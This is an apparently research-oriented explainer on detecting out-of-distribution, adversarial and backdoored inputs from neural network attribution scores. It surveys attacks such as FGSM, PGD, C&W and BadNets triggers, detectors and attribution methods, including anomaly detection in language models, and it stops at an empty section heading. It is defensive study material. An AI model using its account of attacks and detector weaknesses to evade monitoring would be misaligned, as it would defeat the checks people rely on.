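# Detecting Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Inputs from a Neural Network's Attribution Scores

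## Anomalous inputs, detectors and explanations

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. It passes each input through layers of units called neurons, and the number a neuron outputs for a given input is its activation. The last hidden layer, or penultimate layer, feeds a final layer that computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and people usually treat the largest as the classifier's confidence.

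An attribution score measures how much one part of a network, such as a hidden neuron, contributed to a chosen output. Researchers devised these scores to explain a network's answers to people. Some have since fed them to a detector, a second program that flags inputs for which the classifier's answer should not be trusted. The value of this approach depends on whether attribution scores give a detector useful information that it can't get from the raw activations, and on whether a detector built using examples of some attacks also detects others.

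### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so a modest lead for one logit becomes near-certainty. With two classes, a lead of 3 gives 95% confidence and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%. Softmax does not check whether the input resembles the training data, and there is usually no class for "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

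Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common design, can become arbitrarily confident on inputs far from the training data. Each neuron in a ReLU network passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies a linear formula in each. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger number, it eventually stays in one region. From there every logit changes at a constant rate, the logit with the highest rate pulls ahead without limit, and the probability of its class approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the weights, and rescaling the outputs afterwards does not prevent it.

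The theorem does not strictly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum, but a network can still be overconfident on unusual images. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane and truck. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of the same kind and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that this kind of drop is regular enough to use as a baseline detector. But the network's average confidence was 100% on images that Hein and colleagues had altered to fool it.

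### Kinds of anomaly

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the kind of data the model learned from. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car photograph shown to an animal classifier. They do not count a blurred photograph of a dog as OOD, because a good classifier should still label it "dog". When they mixed such degraded but legitimate images in with the normal ones, every current method had serious difficulty making this distinction.

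An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed a network's answer for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon" by shifting each pixel value by 0.007, too little for a person to notice. They attribute the error to many small changes adding up. In a linear model with 150,000 inputs, shifting each input by 0.007 in the direction that increases the output raises it by about 1,050 times the average size of a weight.

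A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues planted one in a network that recognised traffic signs, then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On clean images, the network was about as accurate as one without the backdoor, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor.

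An attacker who crafts an adversarial example exploits whatever the network happened to learn, whereas a backdoor triggers behavior that the network was trained to produce, so we have no reason to expect the two attacks to produce the same patterns inside the network. OOD inputs can also occur without an attacker.

Researchers test detectors of adversarial examples mostly on a few standard attacks. The three below all use the network's gradients, which measure how the output would change with each pixel, so they assume an attacker with full access to the model.

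- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the whole input in one step; as Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), its design aims at speed and not at the smallest possible change.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the input back within the permitted amount of change.
- The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) treats the task as an optimisation problem, searching for an input that is both misclassified and as close as possible to the original.

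Each attack also needs a measure of how close the altered input is to the original. The usual measures are the number of pixels changed (L0), the straight-line distance (L2) and the largest change to any single pixel (L∞). A detector that does well against attacks using one measure may do worse against attacks using another.

### What a detector consists of

Nearly every detector discussed here takes some numbers (its features) from the model, reduces them to a single anomaly score, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold.

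Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025) group earlier methods by the features they use: logits or the probabilities computed from them, activations (usually in the penultimate layer), or gradients. For *NERO*, their detector for medical images, they propose a different kind of feature, attribution scores for the penultimate neurons. The list of attribution scores for one input is its attribution signature.

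A neuron's activation can differ greatly from its attribution, which in the simplest method is the activation multiplied by the neuron's weight towards a class. A neuron with activation 10 and weight 0.01 contributes only 0.1 to that class's logit, while a less active neuron with activation 2 and weight 3 contributes 6.

If examples of both normal and anomalous inputs are available, one can train a second classifier on their features to produce a score. Otherwise, one can describe the features of normal inputs and score a new input by how far its features depart from them.

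Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average of the normal data, scaled by how much those data vary in each direction. If one neuron's activation typically varies by 10 and another's by 1, a departure of 5 from the average is unremarkable in the first and extreme in the second. Mahalanobis distance reflects this difference, unlike ordinary distance. For a classifier, researchers usually compute an average for each class and measure the distance to the nearest one. This method assumes that the activations for every class follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread, which is often false. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two image classifiers on the same OOD images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images. One classifier's detector accepted 31% of the OOD images as normal, while the other's accepted 58%, even though the second classifier was more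 accurate. Müller and Hein attributed the problem to the overall size (Euclidean norm) of the activations, which varied far more than the bell-shaped model allows. Inputs with small activations tended to get low anomaly scores whatever they showed, and plain black images could pass as normal. Dividing each input's activations by their norm consistently improved detection across 44 models.

The local outlier factor (LOF) avoids the assumption about shape. It compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours. A point gets a high score if it lies in a sparse area while its neighbours lie in dense ones. Points in a region that is sparse throughout get lower scores, so LOF is less likely to flag a rare but legitimate type of input.

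Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods and found that none beat the rest on every dataset, which is a reason to be wary of any method that has been tested on only one or two.

### Measuring a detector

The AUROC (the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false ones) is the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose twenty normal inputs have the scores 1, 2, ..., 20, and twenty anomalies have the scores 4.5, 5.5 and eighteen values above 20. The anomaly at 4.5 scores higher than four normal inputs, the one at 5.5 scores higher than five, and each of the other eighteen scores higher than all twenty. The anomaly therefore has the higher score in 369 of the 400 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92.

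An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the score usually rates ordinary inputs as more anomalous than the anomalous ones. When Hein and colleagues used low confidence as the sign of an anomaly, the AUROC for altered CIFAR-10 images was 0.034, because the network was nearly always more confident on an altered image than on an ordinary one.

FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the error rate on one class at the threshold that correctly identifies 95% of the other. Papers differ on which class they treat as positive, and the choice can change the FPR95 of the same detector. In the example, if normal inputs are positive, a threshold just above 19 accepts 95% of them but also lets through two of the twenty anomalies, so FPR95 is 10%. If anomalies are positive, the threshold must be just below 5.5 to catch 95% of them. It then flags fifteen of the twenty normal inputs, so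 FPR95 is 75%.

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses the first convention and reports the share of OOD inputs classified as normal. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD inputs the positive class but sets the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs are classified correctly. Taken literally, these definitions would make the false positive rate 5% for every detector, so the benchmark presumably also reports the share of OOD inputs classified as normal. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because it is the same whichever class is called positive.

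Neither number measures how well a detector works when anomalies are rare. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs raises a false alarm on the other 5%. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are anomalous and a detector with this threshold catches 95 of them, it also flags 5% of the 99,900 normal inputs, or 4,995. Only about one in 54 alarms would then be a real anomaly.

| Anomalies per 100,000 inputs | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
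|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 100 | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Published tests tend to resemble the top row. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) built a detector on attribution signatures. They tested it on 9,339 normal and 7,995 adversarial images from CIFAR-10 and discussed its detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Such a test can compare detectors fairly, but it reveals little about how a detector would perform in daily use. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, that anomaly detection in cybersecurity needs very low rates of both false alarms and misses.

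### The hypothesis

Attribution-based detection is based on the idea that a network may produce an ordinary-looking output from an abnormal input for unusual reasons, and that those reasons may show in the attribution scores. Fidel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of pattern that a network learns. Some are robust, such as the wheels and windows of a car. Others predict the class well in the training data but change completely when the input is altered slightly. An attacker limited to small changes has to exploit the fragile patterns, so the network's classification of an adversarial example should depend on them more than its classification of a normal image does.

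Fidel and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a car that an attack caused the network to classify as a cat. Its attribution signature kept two of the five bands typical of cars and acquired part of a patch typical of cats. They call their reading speculation, and one image could not establish it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, start from a broader version of this idea, that anomalous inputs produce statistically unusual behaviour inside the network. They judge what is unusual by comparison with a trusted set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally, and they tried both activations and attribution scores as features.

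Attribution may not add much, because in an ordinary layered network with fixed weights, one layer's activations determine everything that comes after it, including the logits and the gradients. Attribution scores for that layer are therefore a function of its activations and contain no extra information. They can still play down neurons that are active without affecting the output, which may make an anomaly easier for a simple score to detect, but may also hide it. Chhetri and colleagues seem to have had the risk of hiding an anomaly in mind, since their score includes a term for the activations of the *least* relevant neurons, where they expected subtle signs of an OOD input.

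Backdoors are also an awkward case. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign networks devoted to detecting whether the trigger is present. Those neurons should stand out in an attribution signature, but also in the raw activations. An attacker who knows about the detector can also look for an input whose attributions appear normal. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the field has a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

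An explanation can serve as a detector's input, or it can show a person why the detector reached its verdict. In the first use, no one needs to look at the attribution scores, and the test is whether they improve detection. In the second, the detector may work on logits or activations alone, with an explanation computed afterwards to show a doctor or an analyst why it flagged the input. The test is then whether that person understands the case better or makes better decisions. Chhetri and colleagues do both. Their detector scores endoscopy images by neuron relevance, and they also display maps of the image regions behind the most relevant neurons. The detection rates they report are evidence only for the first use.

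## How attribution scores are computed for hidden neurons

An attribution method starts from a chosen output, usually the logit of one class, and a hidden layer. It treats the part of the network between them as a function F that maps the layer's activations a₁, a₂, ... to the output's value. The method divides this value, or its difference from some starting value, among the layer's neurons. Most methods therefore need a reference, which is a set of activations r₁, r₂, ... that represents an absent or uninformative signal. Common choices are zero, the activations produced by a black image, and the average activations over normal data.

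The methods differ most when later layers saturate, so one small example can illustrate all of them. Suppose the output is F = min(a₁ + a₂, 1), the sum of two neurons' activations capped at 1. Both activations are 1, and the reference is zero. The output is then 1, and either neuron could have produced it alone.

### Leave-one-out and gradient times activation

Leave-one-out is the most direct method. Set neuron j to its reference value, keep the others as they are, run the rest of the network again and record how far the output falls:

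F(a) − F(a with aⱼ replaced by rⱼ)

A positive score means that the neuron's actual value produced a higher output than the reference value did. Scoring a layer of M neurons takes M extra forward passes (runs from input to output). In the capped example, both neurons score 0 because the output stays at 1 when either is removed.

Gradient times activation avoids the reruns by using the slope of the output at the current activations:

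aⱼ × ∂F/∂aⱼ

One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to compute every score, because the backward pass gives the gradients of one output with respect to all neurons at once. The reference is implicitly zero. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the score takes its sign from the gradient. It is positive if the neuron supports the class and negative if the neuron counts against it. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that the activation alone can't show this difference.

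The formula extends the local slope down to zero, so the score is wrong when the slope of F changes along the way. In the capped example, the slope at (1, 1) is zero, so both neurons again score 0. The score can also be too high. If the later layers respond to a neuron only when its activation is above 1, so that F = max(a − 1, 0), an activation of 3 produces an output of 2 but gets a score of 3.

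Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several measures with leave-one-out on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. For 100 photographs, they took the ten filters (groups of neurons that share weights) each measure ranked highest and recorded how far the top logit fell when they removed each one. Gradient times activation had a correlation of 0.92 with this fall, though they caution that the test favours this measure because removing filters one at a time is much like taking a gradient. Raw activation had a correlation of 0.07, so at least in this network, a filter's activity was almost unrelated to how much the prediction depended on it.

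### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a path from the reference to the actual activations:

(aⱼ − rⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aⱼ at r + t(a − r) dt

In the capped example, the sum reaches the cap halfway along the path. The output's slope with respect to each neuron is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each neuron scores 0.5. The scores add up to F(a) − F(r), a property called completeness. A positive score means the neuron's move away from the reference raised the output.

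There are two ways to choose the path. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) moves the activations in a straight line from zero, in ten steps. Dhamdhere and colleagues instead move the input in a straight line, for example from a black image to the photograph, let the hidden activations change with it, and call the resulting score conductance. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that conductance equals integrated gradients along the curved path that the activations take. It can therefore be approximated by a sum over steps, where each term is the neuron's gradient multiplied by the change in its activation since the previous step.

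With n steps, either version requires n forward and n backward passes. On a classifier of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues measured 564 seconds for ten steps, compared with 14 seconds for the gradient times the difference from the reference, although they note that better batching would narrow the gap. When they reset the 10% of neurons that had moved furthest from the reference, the two methods' scores predicted the change in output with nearly the same error. They advise against relying on the faster method elsewhere because of saturation.

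Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, found that integrated gradients was the strongest method overall across tables, text and images, though results varied with the type of data and the architecture. They scored explanations of input features by deleting features and measuring the model's performance, so their result is only indirect evidence about hidden neurons.

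### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards. At each layer it divides the relevance Rₖ of a neuron k among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied. The simplest rule, LRP-0, is

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) × Rₖ

where wⱼₖ is the weight from neuron j to neuron k. Chhetri and colleagues include the bias in the lower sum as an extra neuron with activation 1, so some of the relevance goes to the bias. The cost is one forward pass and one backward sweep. If the sweep starts from a single logit, a positive score means that the neuron pushed that logit up.

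Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, repeat an observation by Shrikumar and others that LRP is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every reference activation set to zero. DeepLIFT also works backwards, but at each non-linear step it replaces the slope with the change in the step's output from the reference, divided by the change in its input.

LRP-0 in effect uses the ratio of a neuron's output to its input. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, the same as the slope, so LRP-0 and gradient times activation give the same scores in a ReLU network. In the capped example, the LRP-0 scores depend on how the cap is built. If the cap is a single activation function, its input is 2 and its output is 1, so each neuron gets 0.5. If the same cap is built from a ReLU and a bias, as 1 − max(1 − a₁ − a₂, 0), all the relevance goes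 to the bias and both neurons get 0. Shrikumar and colleagues raise a similar objection to DeepLIFT, which can give slightly different scores for two networks that compute the same function, but integrated gradients does not have this problem.

### Shapley values and DeepExplainer

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the M neurons. Let v(S) be the expected output when only the activations of the neurons in a set S are known. The score of neuron j is a weighted average of what it adds to every set that lacks it:

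φⱼ = Σ over sets S without j of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The weights are equivalent to adding the neurons one by one in every possible order and averaging what each neuron adds. In the capped example, the first neuron adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the contributions add up to the output, missing features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

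Calculating exact Shapley values for M neurons involves 2^M sets of neurons, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for the 64-neuron layer that Fidel and colleagues explained in their CIFAR-10 network. They used an approximation, DeepExplainer, which applies rules like those of DeepLIFT to a set of background examples and averages the results. The original version used the average input as its only reference; *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) replaced this with a background distribution. The change matters because a non-linear network's output for the average input generally differs from its average output.

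The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number N of background examples, while the error in the expected values shrinks only as 1/√N. According to the documentation of SHAP, the library that contains DeepExplainer, 100 examples are enough for a good estimate and 1,000 for a very good one. The scores for an input add up to the difference between the network's output for that input and its average output over the background examples.

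The sign of a Shapley value has a different meaning from the sign of gradient times activation. For a neuron with weight 3 towards a class, an average activation of 2 and a current activation of 1, gradient times activation is +3 because the neuron supports the class, while the Shapley value is −3 because the neuron supports the class less than it does on average.

### Attribution patching

Researchers who study language models often ask what would happen if a component behaved as it does on another input. Activation patching answers this directly: run the model on both inputs, copy the component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure the change in the output. Each component needs a forward pass of its own, and *AtP* (2024) notes that a modern model may have billions of them. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced an estimate based on gradients:

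(rⱼ − aⱼ) × ∂F/∂aⱼ

where rⱼ is the activation to be copied in. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components, as *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains. Here a positive score means that the replacement would *raise* the output, so the component was holding it down. The sign is therefore the opposite of that in the other methods.

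Johnston and colleagues used attribution patching to make features for a detector. They scored attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another, by their effect on the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No". The simplest version estimates the effect of replacing a head's activation with its mean. Once that mean is stored, a new input needs only one forward and one backward pass. A head's activation is a list of numbers, so the method multiplies the change in each number by the corresponding gradient and sums the products to get one score per head.

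The estimate has the same weakness as gradient times activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of its error to non-linear steps in the layers after the component. The leading error term is half the curvature of the output in the direction of the replacement. This term can't be estimated from the component's own curvature, because the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it. Adding the term back takes roughly three times as much computation as a backward pass for each corrected component. Splitting the correction into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models on which Johnston and colleagues tested their detectors.

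These errors are partly systematic. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, a small language model, and that a component's error tended to recur across prompts for the same task. By measuring a few effects exactly and using them to correct the rest, they cut the error in average effects on a factual-recall task by 75% to 79%. An error that is the same on every input doesn't harm a detector, because it shifts each input's score and the normal average by the same amount. Error that varies between inputs can obscure the signature, or can itself differ between normal and anomalous inputs.

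| Method | Reference | Passes for one output | Scores in the capped example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | chosen by the user | M + 1 forward | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient times activation | zero | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | chosen by the user | n forward, n backward | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LRP-0 | zero | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 0, depending on construction |
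| Exact Shapley values | background data | 2^M sets of neurons | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| DeepExplainer | N background examples | proportional to N | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Attribution patching | another input, or a mean | 1 or 2 forward, 1 backward | 0 and 0 |

### What attribution emphasises and what it hides

At the penultimate layer, the methods' scores differ only in sign and by a constant for each neuron. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias, so the gradient is the weight and the scores need no backward pass. Gradient times activation and LRP-0 give wⱼaⱼ. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients give wⱼ(aⱼ − rⱼ), and attribution patching gives the same with the sign reversed.

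Suppose the penultimate layer has two neurons with mean activations of (2, 2) on normal data, and their weights towards one class are 3 and 0.1. One new input has activations (3, 2) and another has (2, 3), so both activation vectors are a Euclidean distance of 1 from the mean. Relative to the mean, their attributions are (3, 0) and (0, 0.1), which puts the first input thirty times as far from the mean as the second.

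Attribution gives large weights to changes in neurons that strongly affect the predicted class and small weights to changes in neurons that don't. This helps a detector catch attacks while ignoring harmless deviations, because an attacker who wants to change the answer has to change the logits. But it can also make a detector miss OOD images, which may well activate neurons that hardly matter for the predicted class. The weights come from training for classification, so they aren't guaranteed to suit detection.

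### Why the choice of distance matters

Shapley values follow the same pattern. Lundberg and Lee give the result for a linear model with independent features: the Shapley value of neuron j for the logit of class c is

φⱼ = w_jc (aⱼ − E[aⱼ])

where E[aⱼ] is the neuron's average activation. The reason is that learning aⱼ changes the expected logit by this same amount whichever other neurons are already known, so averaging over all the orders changes nothing. If the neurons are not independent, an exact Shapley value can also credit one neuron for what it reveals about another, but DeepExplainer does not attempt this.

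So the attribution signature for a logit is the list of activations, shifted and with each entry multiplied by a fixed number. Mahalanobis distance cancels that multiplication because it scales distances from the mean by how much the normal data vary. Suppose each activation in the example has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the two vary independently. Both inputs are then 2 standard deviations from the mean. The attributions have standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.05, so their distances from the mean, 3 and 0.1, are also 2 standard deviations.

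The general proof takes one line. Let d be the vector of departures from the mean, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and W the diagonal matrix of the weights. The attributions depart from their mean by Wd and have covariance WΣW, so their squared distance is

(Wd)ᵀ (WΣW)⁻¹ (Wd) = dᵀ W W⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ W⁻¹ W d = dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d

which is the squared distance for the activations. The proof requires that Σ has an inverse and that no weight is zero. It also requires the same logit for every input. If the detector explains whichever class the network predicts, the weights change with the prediction, and a distance with one shared covariance matrix will change too. Fitting a separate mean and covariance for each predicted class makes the two distances equal again.

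The same argument applies when scores are computed for all the classes. Fidel and colleagues' signature for CIFAR-10 has 640 entries, one for each combination of 64 neurons and ten classes. If the scores explain logits, all 640 entries are linear functions of the same 64 activations.

Any gain at this layer must therefore have another source. One possibility is a score that depends on scale, such as ordinary distance, or the local outlier factor when it uses ordinary distance to find neighbours. For these scores, attribution acts as a set of importance weights. A neural network trained as a detector could learn such weights from the activations, but with limited data it may do better if they are supplied.

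Another possibility is to drop some dimensions, and a common first step is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. In the example, the two activations vary equally, so PCA gives no basis for keeping one over the other. The attributions vary thirty times as much in the first neuron as in the second, so if PCA keeps only one dimension of them, the input (2, 3) looks perfectly normal. Attribution can be a good guide to which neurons to keep, at least for telling classes apart. Dhamdhere and colleagues trained classifiers on a few filters from GoogLeNet. With five filters, accuracy averaged over four sets of labels was 69% when the filters were chosen by conductance and 47% when they were chosen by activation. The same filters may not be good at revealing anomalies, because an anomaly need not resemble any class.

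### Explaining probabilities and earlier layers

The remaining source of gain is a non-linear step between the neuron and the explained output. The nearest one is softmax. With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability p is

∂p/∂aⱼ = p(1 − p)(wⱼ₁ − wⱼ₂)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A neuron with the same activation and weights therefore gets a score about 25 times smaller when the network is confident. The score depends on all the other neurons through p, so no fixed rescaling of the activations can reproduce it.

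*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends logit differences over probabilities because most effects add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere. Using probabilities also makes it harder to compare attributions with activations as detectors, because attributions of a probability contain the network's confidence, which is itself a baseline detector. If these attributions do better than activations, the improvement may come from that confidence.

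A smaller problem with using logits is that a neuron that raises every logit equally gets a score for each class, even though it has no effect on the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues remove this shared contribution by subtracting the neuron's average contribution across classes from its score for each class. Johnston and colleagues explain the difference between two logits, which also removes it.

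The choice of starting values also matters for LRP-0. Chhetri and colleagues start the backward sweep from the network's predictions for all classes. If those predictions were logits, the fraction in the formula would cancel. Each neuron's relevance would be its activation times a constant, and the relevance of the bias would be the same for every input. They report that the bias relevance helps to separate OOD images from normal ones, so they presumably start from something else, such as probabilities. The formula then divides by logits that may be close to zero, so small changes in the input can produce large changes in the scores.

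At an earlier layer, even the attribution of a logit is non-linear, because the gradient depends on which later neurons are active. Suppose the output is max(a₁ − a₂, 0). With activations (3, 1), gradient times activation gives (3, −1). With activations (3, 4), it gives (0, 0), because the ReLU now blocks the first neuron's path to the output, even though that neuron's activation is unchanged. The two activations together still determine the scores, but the scores give the detector each neuron's value already combined with the state of everything downstream, which a simple distance on the activations would not do.

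Attribution is most likely to add information under these conditions, but it is also least stable there, because a tiny change in the input can switch a ReLU on or off and make the scores jump. Such jumps may reveal an adversarial example, but normal inputs produce them too.

### Knowledge matrices

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, September 2026) studies the knowledge matrix, which has one row for each class, one column for each input value (such as a pixel) and one more column for the biases. Each row adds up to the logit of its class. For ReLU networks, at almost every input, each row contains gradient times input for its class and the total contribution of the biases. One backward pass per class is enough to compute the matrix.

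The claim in the title is a theorem with two parts. The first is that activations depend on arbitrary choices of scale. Doubling the weights and bias going into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights coming out doubles its activation without changing the function the network computes. The second is that the activations at an input do not determine how the network behaves nearby. For example, in a single-neuron network with input x = 2, max(x + 1, 0) and max(2x − 1, 0) both give an activation of 3, but the second responds twice as strongly to a change in x. Their knowledge matrices, (2, 1) and (4, −1), differ. In general, the matrix completely determines the network's local behaviour, provided that no input value is zero.

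Neither part shows that a detector needs more than activations. The theorem compares networks with different weights, but a detector is attached to one network with known weights. The scale problem also disappears under a full Mahalanobis distance, which does not change when all of a neuron's activations double. Within one network, however, two inputs can still reach the same penultimate activations through different earlier neurons, and their knowledge matrices can differ. Activations from several layers would also contain much of this information.

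*Hidden Activations Are Not Enough* (Leblanc et al., 2024) proposed detecting adversarial examples from the knowledge matrix. Armenta tested that proposal on AlexNet, an older image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. He fitted six standard detectors to clean images only and ran them against 16 attacks. Penultimate activations did better than the knowledge matrix with five of the six detectors, and the sixth performed close to chance with both. With the best detector for each representation, penultimate activations did better on all 16 attacks, with an average AUROC of 0.918 against 0.798 for the knowledge matrix. A Mahalanobis detector that used activations from several layers reached 0.937.

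Armenta therefore drops the detection claim and points out that a representation can describe a function completely without making anomalies easy to separate. The results from a Mahalanobis detector also support this. Its AUROC was 0.817 when he kept only the knowledge matrix's 16 leading directions, and fell steadily to 0.590 as he restored more. The restored directions seem to have added mostly variation that the detector could not use. The test covers one small network and attributes logits to pixels, so it does not rule out a gain from attributing them to hidden neurons.

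## Detectors trained on examples of attacks

Someone who has examples of attacks can compute an attribution signature for every normal and attacked image and train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart, without choosing a distance or deciding in advance which neurons matter. The best-known detectors of this kind date from 2019 and 2020. Several successors from 2025 and 2026 keep the trained classifier but feed it different features.

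### SHAP signatures

Fidel and colleagues first built a set of normal and attacked images. To make each attacked image, their program randomly picked a normal image, an attack method, a distance measure, the attack's settings and a wrong class. It ran the attack and kept the result only if the classifier then chose that class. They did this for ResNet-56, a 56-layer network that labels CIFAR-10 photographs with 93.39% accuracy, and for a small network that labels handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 99.25% accuracy.

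They then ran DeepExplainer on the penultimate layer of each network, which gave every neuron one Shapley value per class. The CIFAR-10 network has 64 neurons in that layer and the MNIST network has 128, so with ten classes the signatures have 640 and 1,280 entries. The signatures include each neuron's contribution to the classes that the network did not predict.

The detector is an ordinary network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 16 neurons and a single output, the estimated probability that the image is an attack. Fidel and colleagues held back a fifth of the training data and stopped training once the error on that fifth had not improved for 20 rounds. They tested the detector on new images altered with the same attacks as the training images.

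| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images for training | 19,463 | 27,239 |
| Attacked images for training | 10,134 | 26,500 |
| Normal images for testing | 9,339 | 9,910 |
| Attacked images for testing | 7,995 | 9,679 |
| Features per image | 640 | 1,280 |
| AUROC on known attacks | 0.966 | 0.967 |

The CIFAR-10 test may have been a little easier than it looks. A classifier with 93.39% accuracy gets exactly 9,339 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images right, so Fidel and colleagues seem to have left out the normal images that the classifier got wrong. Classifiers tend to have low confidence on such images, and including them would probably have raised the false alarm rate.

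Fidel and colleagues compared their detector with seven earlier ones using published results, without running them all on the same images. One of the seven was a classifier trained on activations from internal layers, and its accuracy on known attacks averaged 87%. That figure comes from different attacks and is not an AUROC, so the comparison doesn't show that attribution works better than activations. They do not report training the same detector on the 64 raw activations, which would have tested this directly.

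### Robust and fragile features

Fidel and colleagues explain their results using Ilyas and colleagues' earlier distinction between robust and fragile features. On this account, the signature of an attacked image should mix robust features of the true class with fragile features of the wrong one. Fidel and colleagues chose the penultimate layer because its neurons represent high-level features.

Part of their evidence is visual. They drew each signature as a grid with a row for each neuron and a column for each class, with positive scores in red and negative ones in blue. For the car that the network misclassified as a cat, they suggest that the two car-like rows still visible after the attack are robust features and the three missing rows are fragile ones. This reasoning is circular, because the only sign that a feature is robust is that it survived the attack. A fair test would first measure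 how much each neuron reacts to small changes across many images, then check whether the most reactive neurons contribute more to the classification of attacked images than of unattacked ones.

They also plotted the signatures with UMAP, a method designed to reduce high-dimensional data to two dimensions while keeping neighbouring points close together. The normal test images formed ten clusters, one for each class, and the attacked images formed another. In a second plot, different attacks were spread widely across the attacked region, which they took as a hint that the detector would also work on new attacks. The plots show that the signatures contain enough information to separate these attacks from normal images, but they don't explain why. They also don't show that activations would do worse, since the penultimate activations of a well-trained classifier tend to cluster by class too.

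Fidel and colleagues do not state whether they explained logits or probabilities. In their notation, the softmax output is the network's final layer and the neurons that receive attribution scores are the layer before it, which suggests that they explained probabilities.

If the scores did explain logits, the grid of 640 scores is only another way of showing 64 activations. Each row is approximately the neuron's ten weights multiplied by its activation minus the average, so a row would disappear just because that activation was close to average.

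If the attribution scores explain probabilities, the detector can recover the network's confidence in a class by adding up that class's 64 scores. Many attacks stop soon after the label changes, when two classes have similar probabilities, so confidence alone could be enough to detect them. Some of the AUROC of 0.966 may come from confidence, and training a detector on only the ten probabilities would have shown how much.

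### The spread of leave-one-out scores

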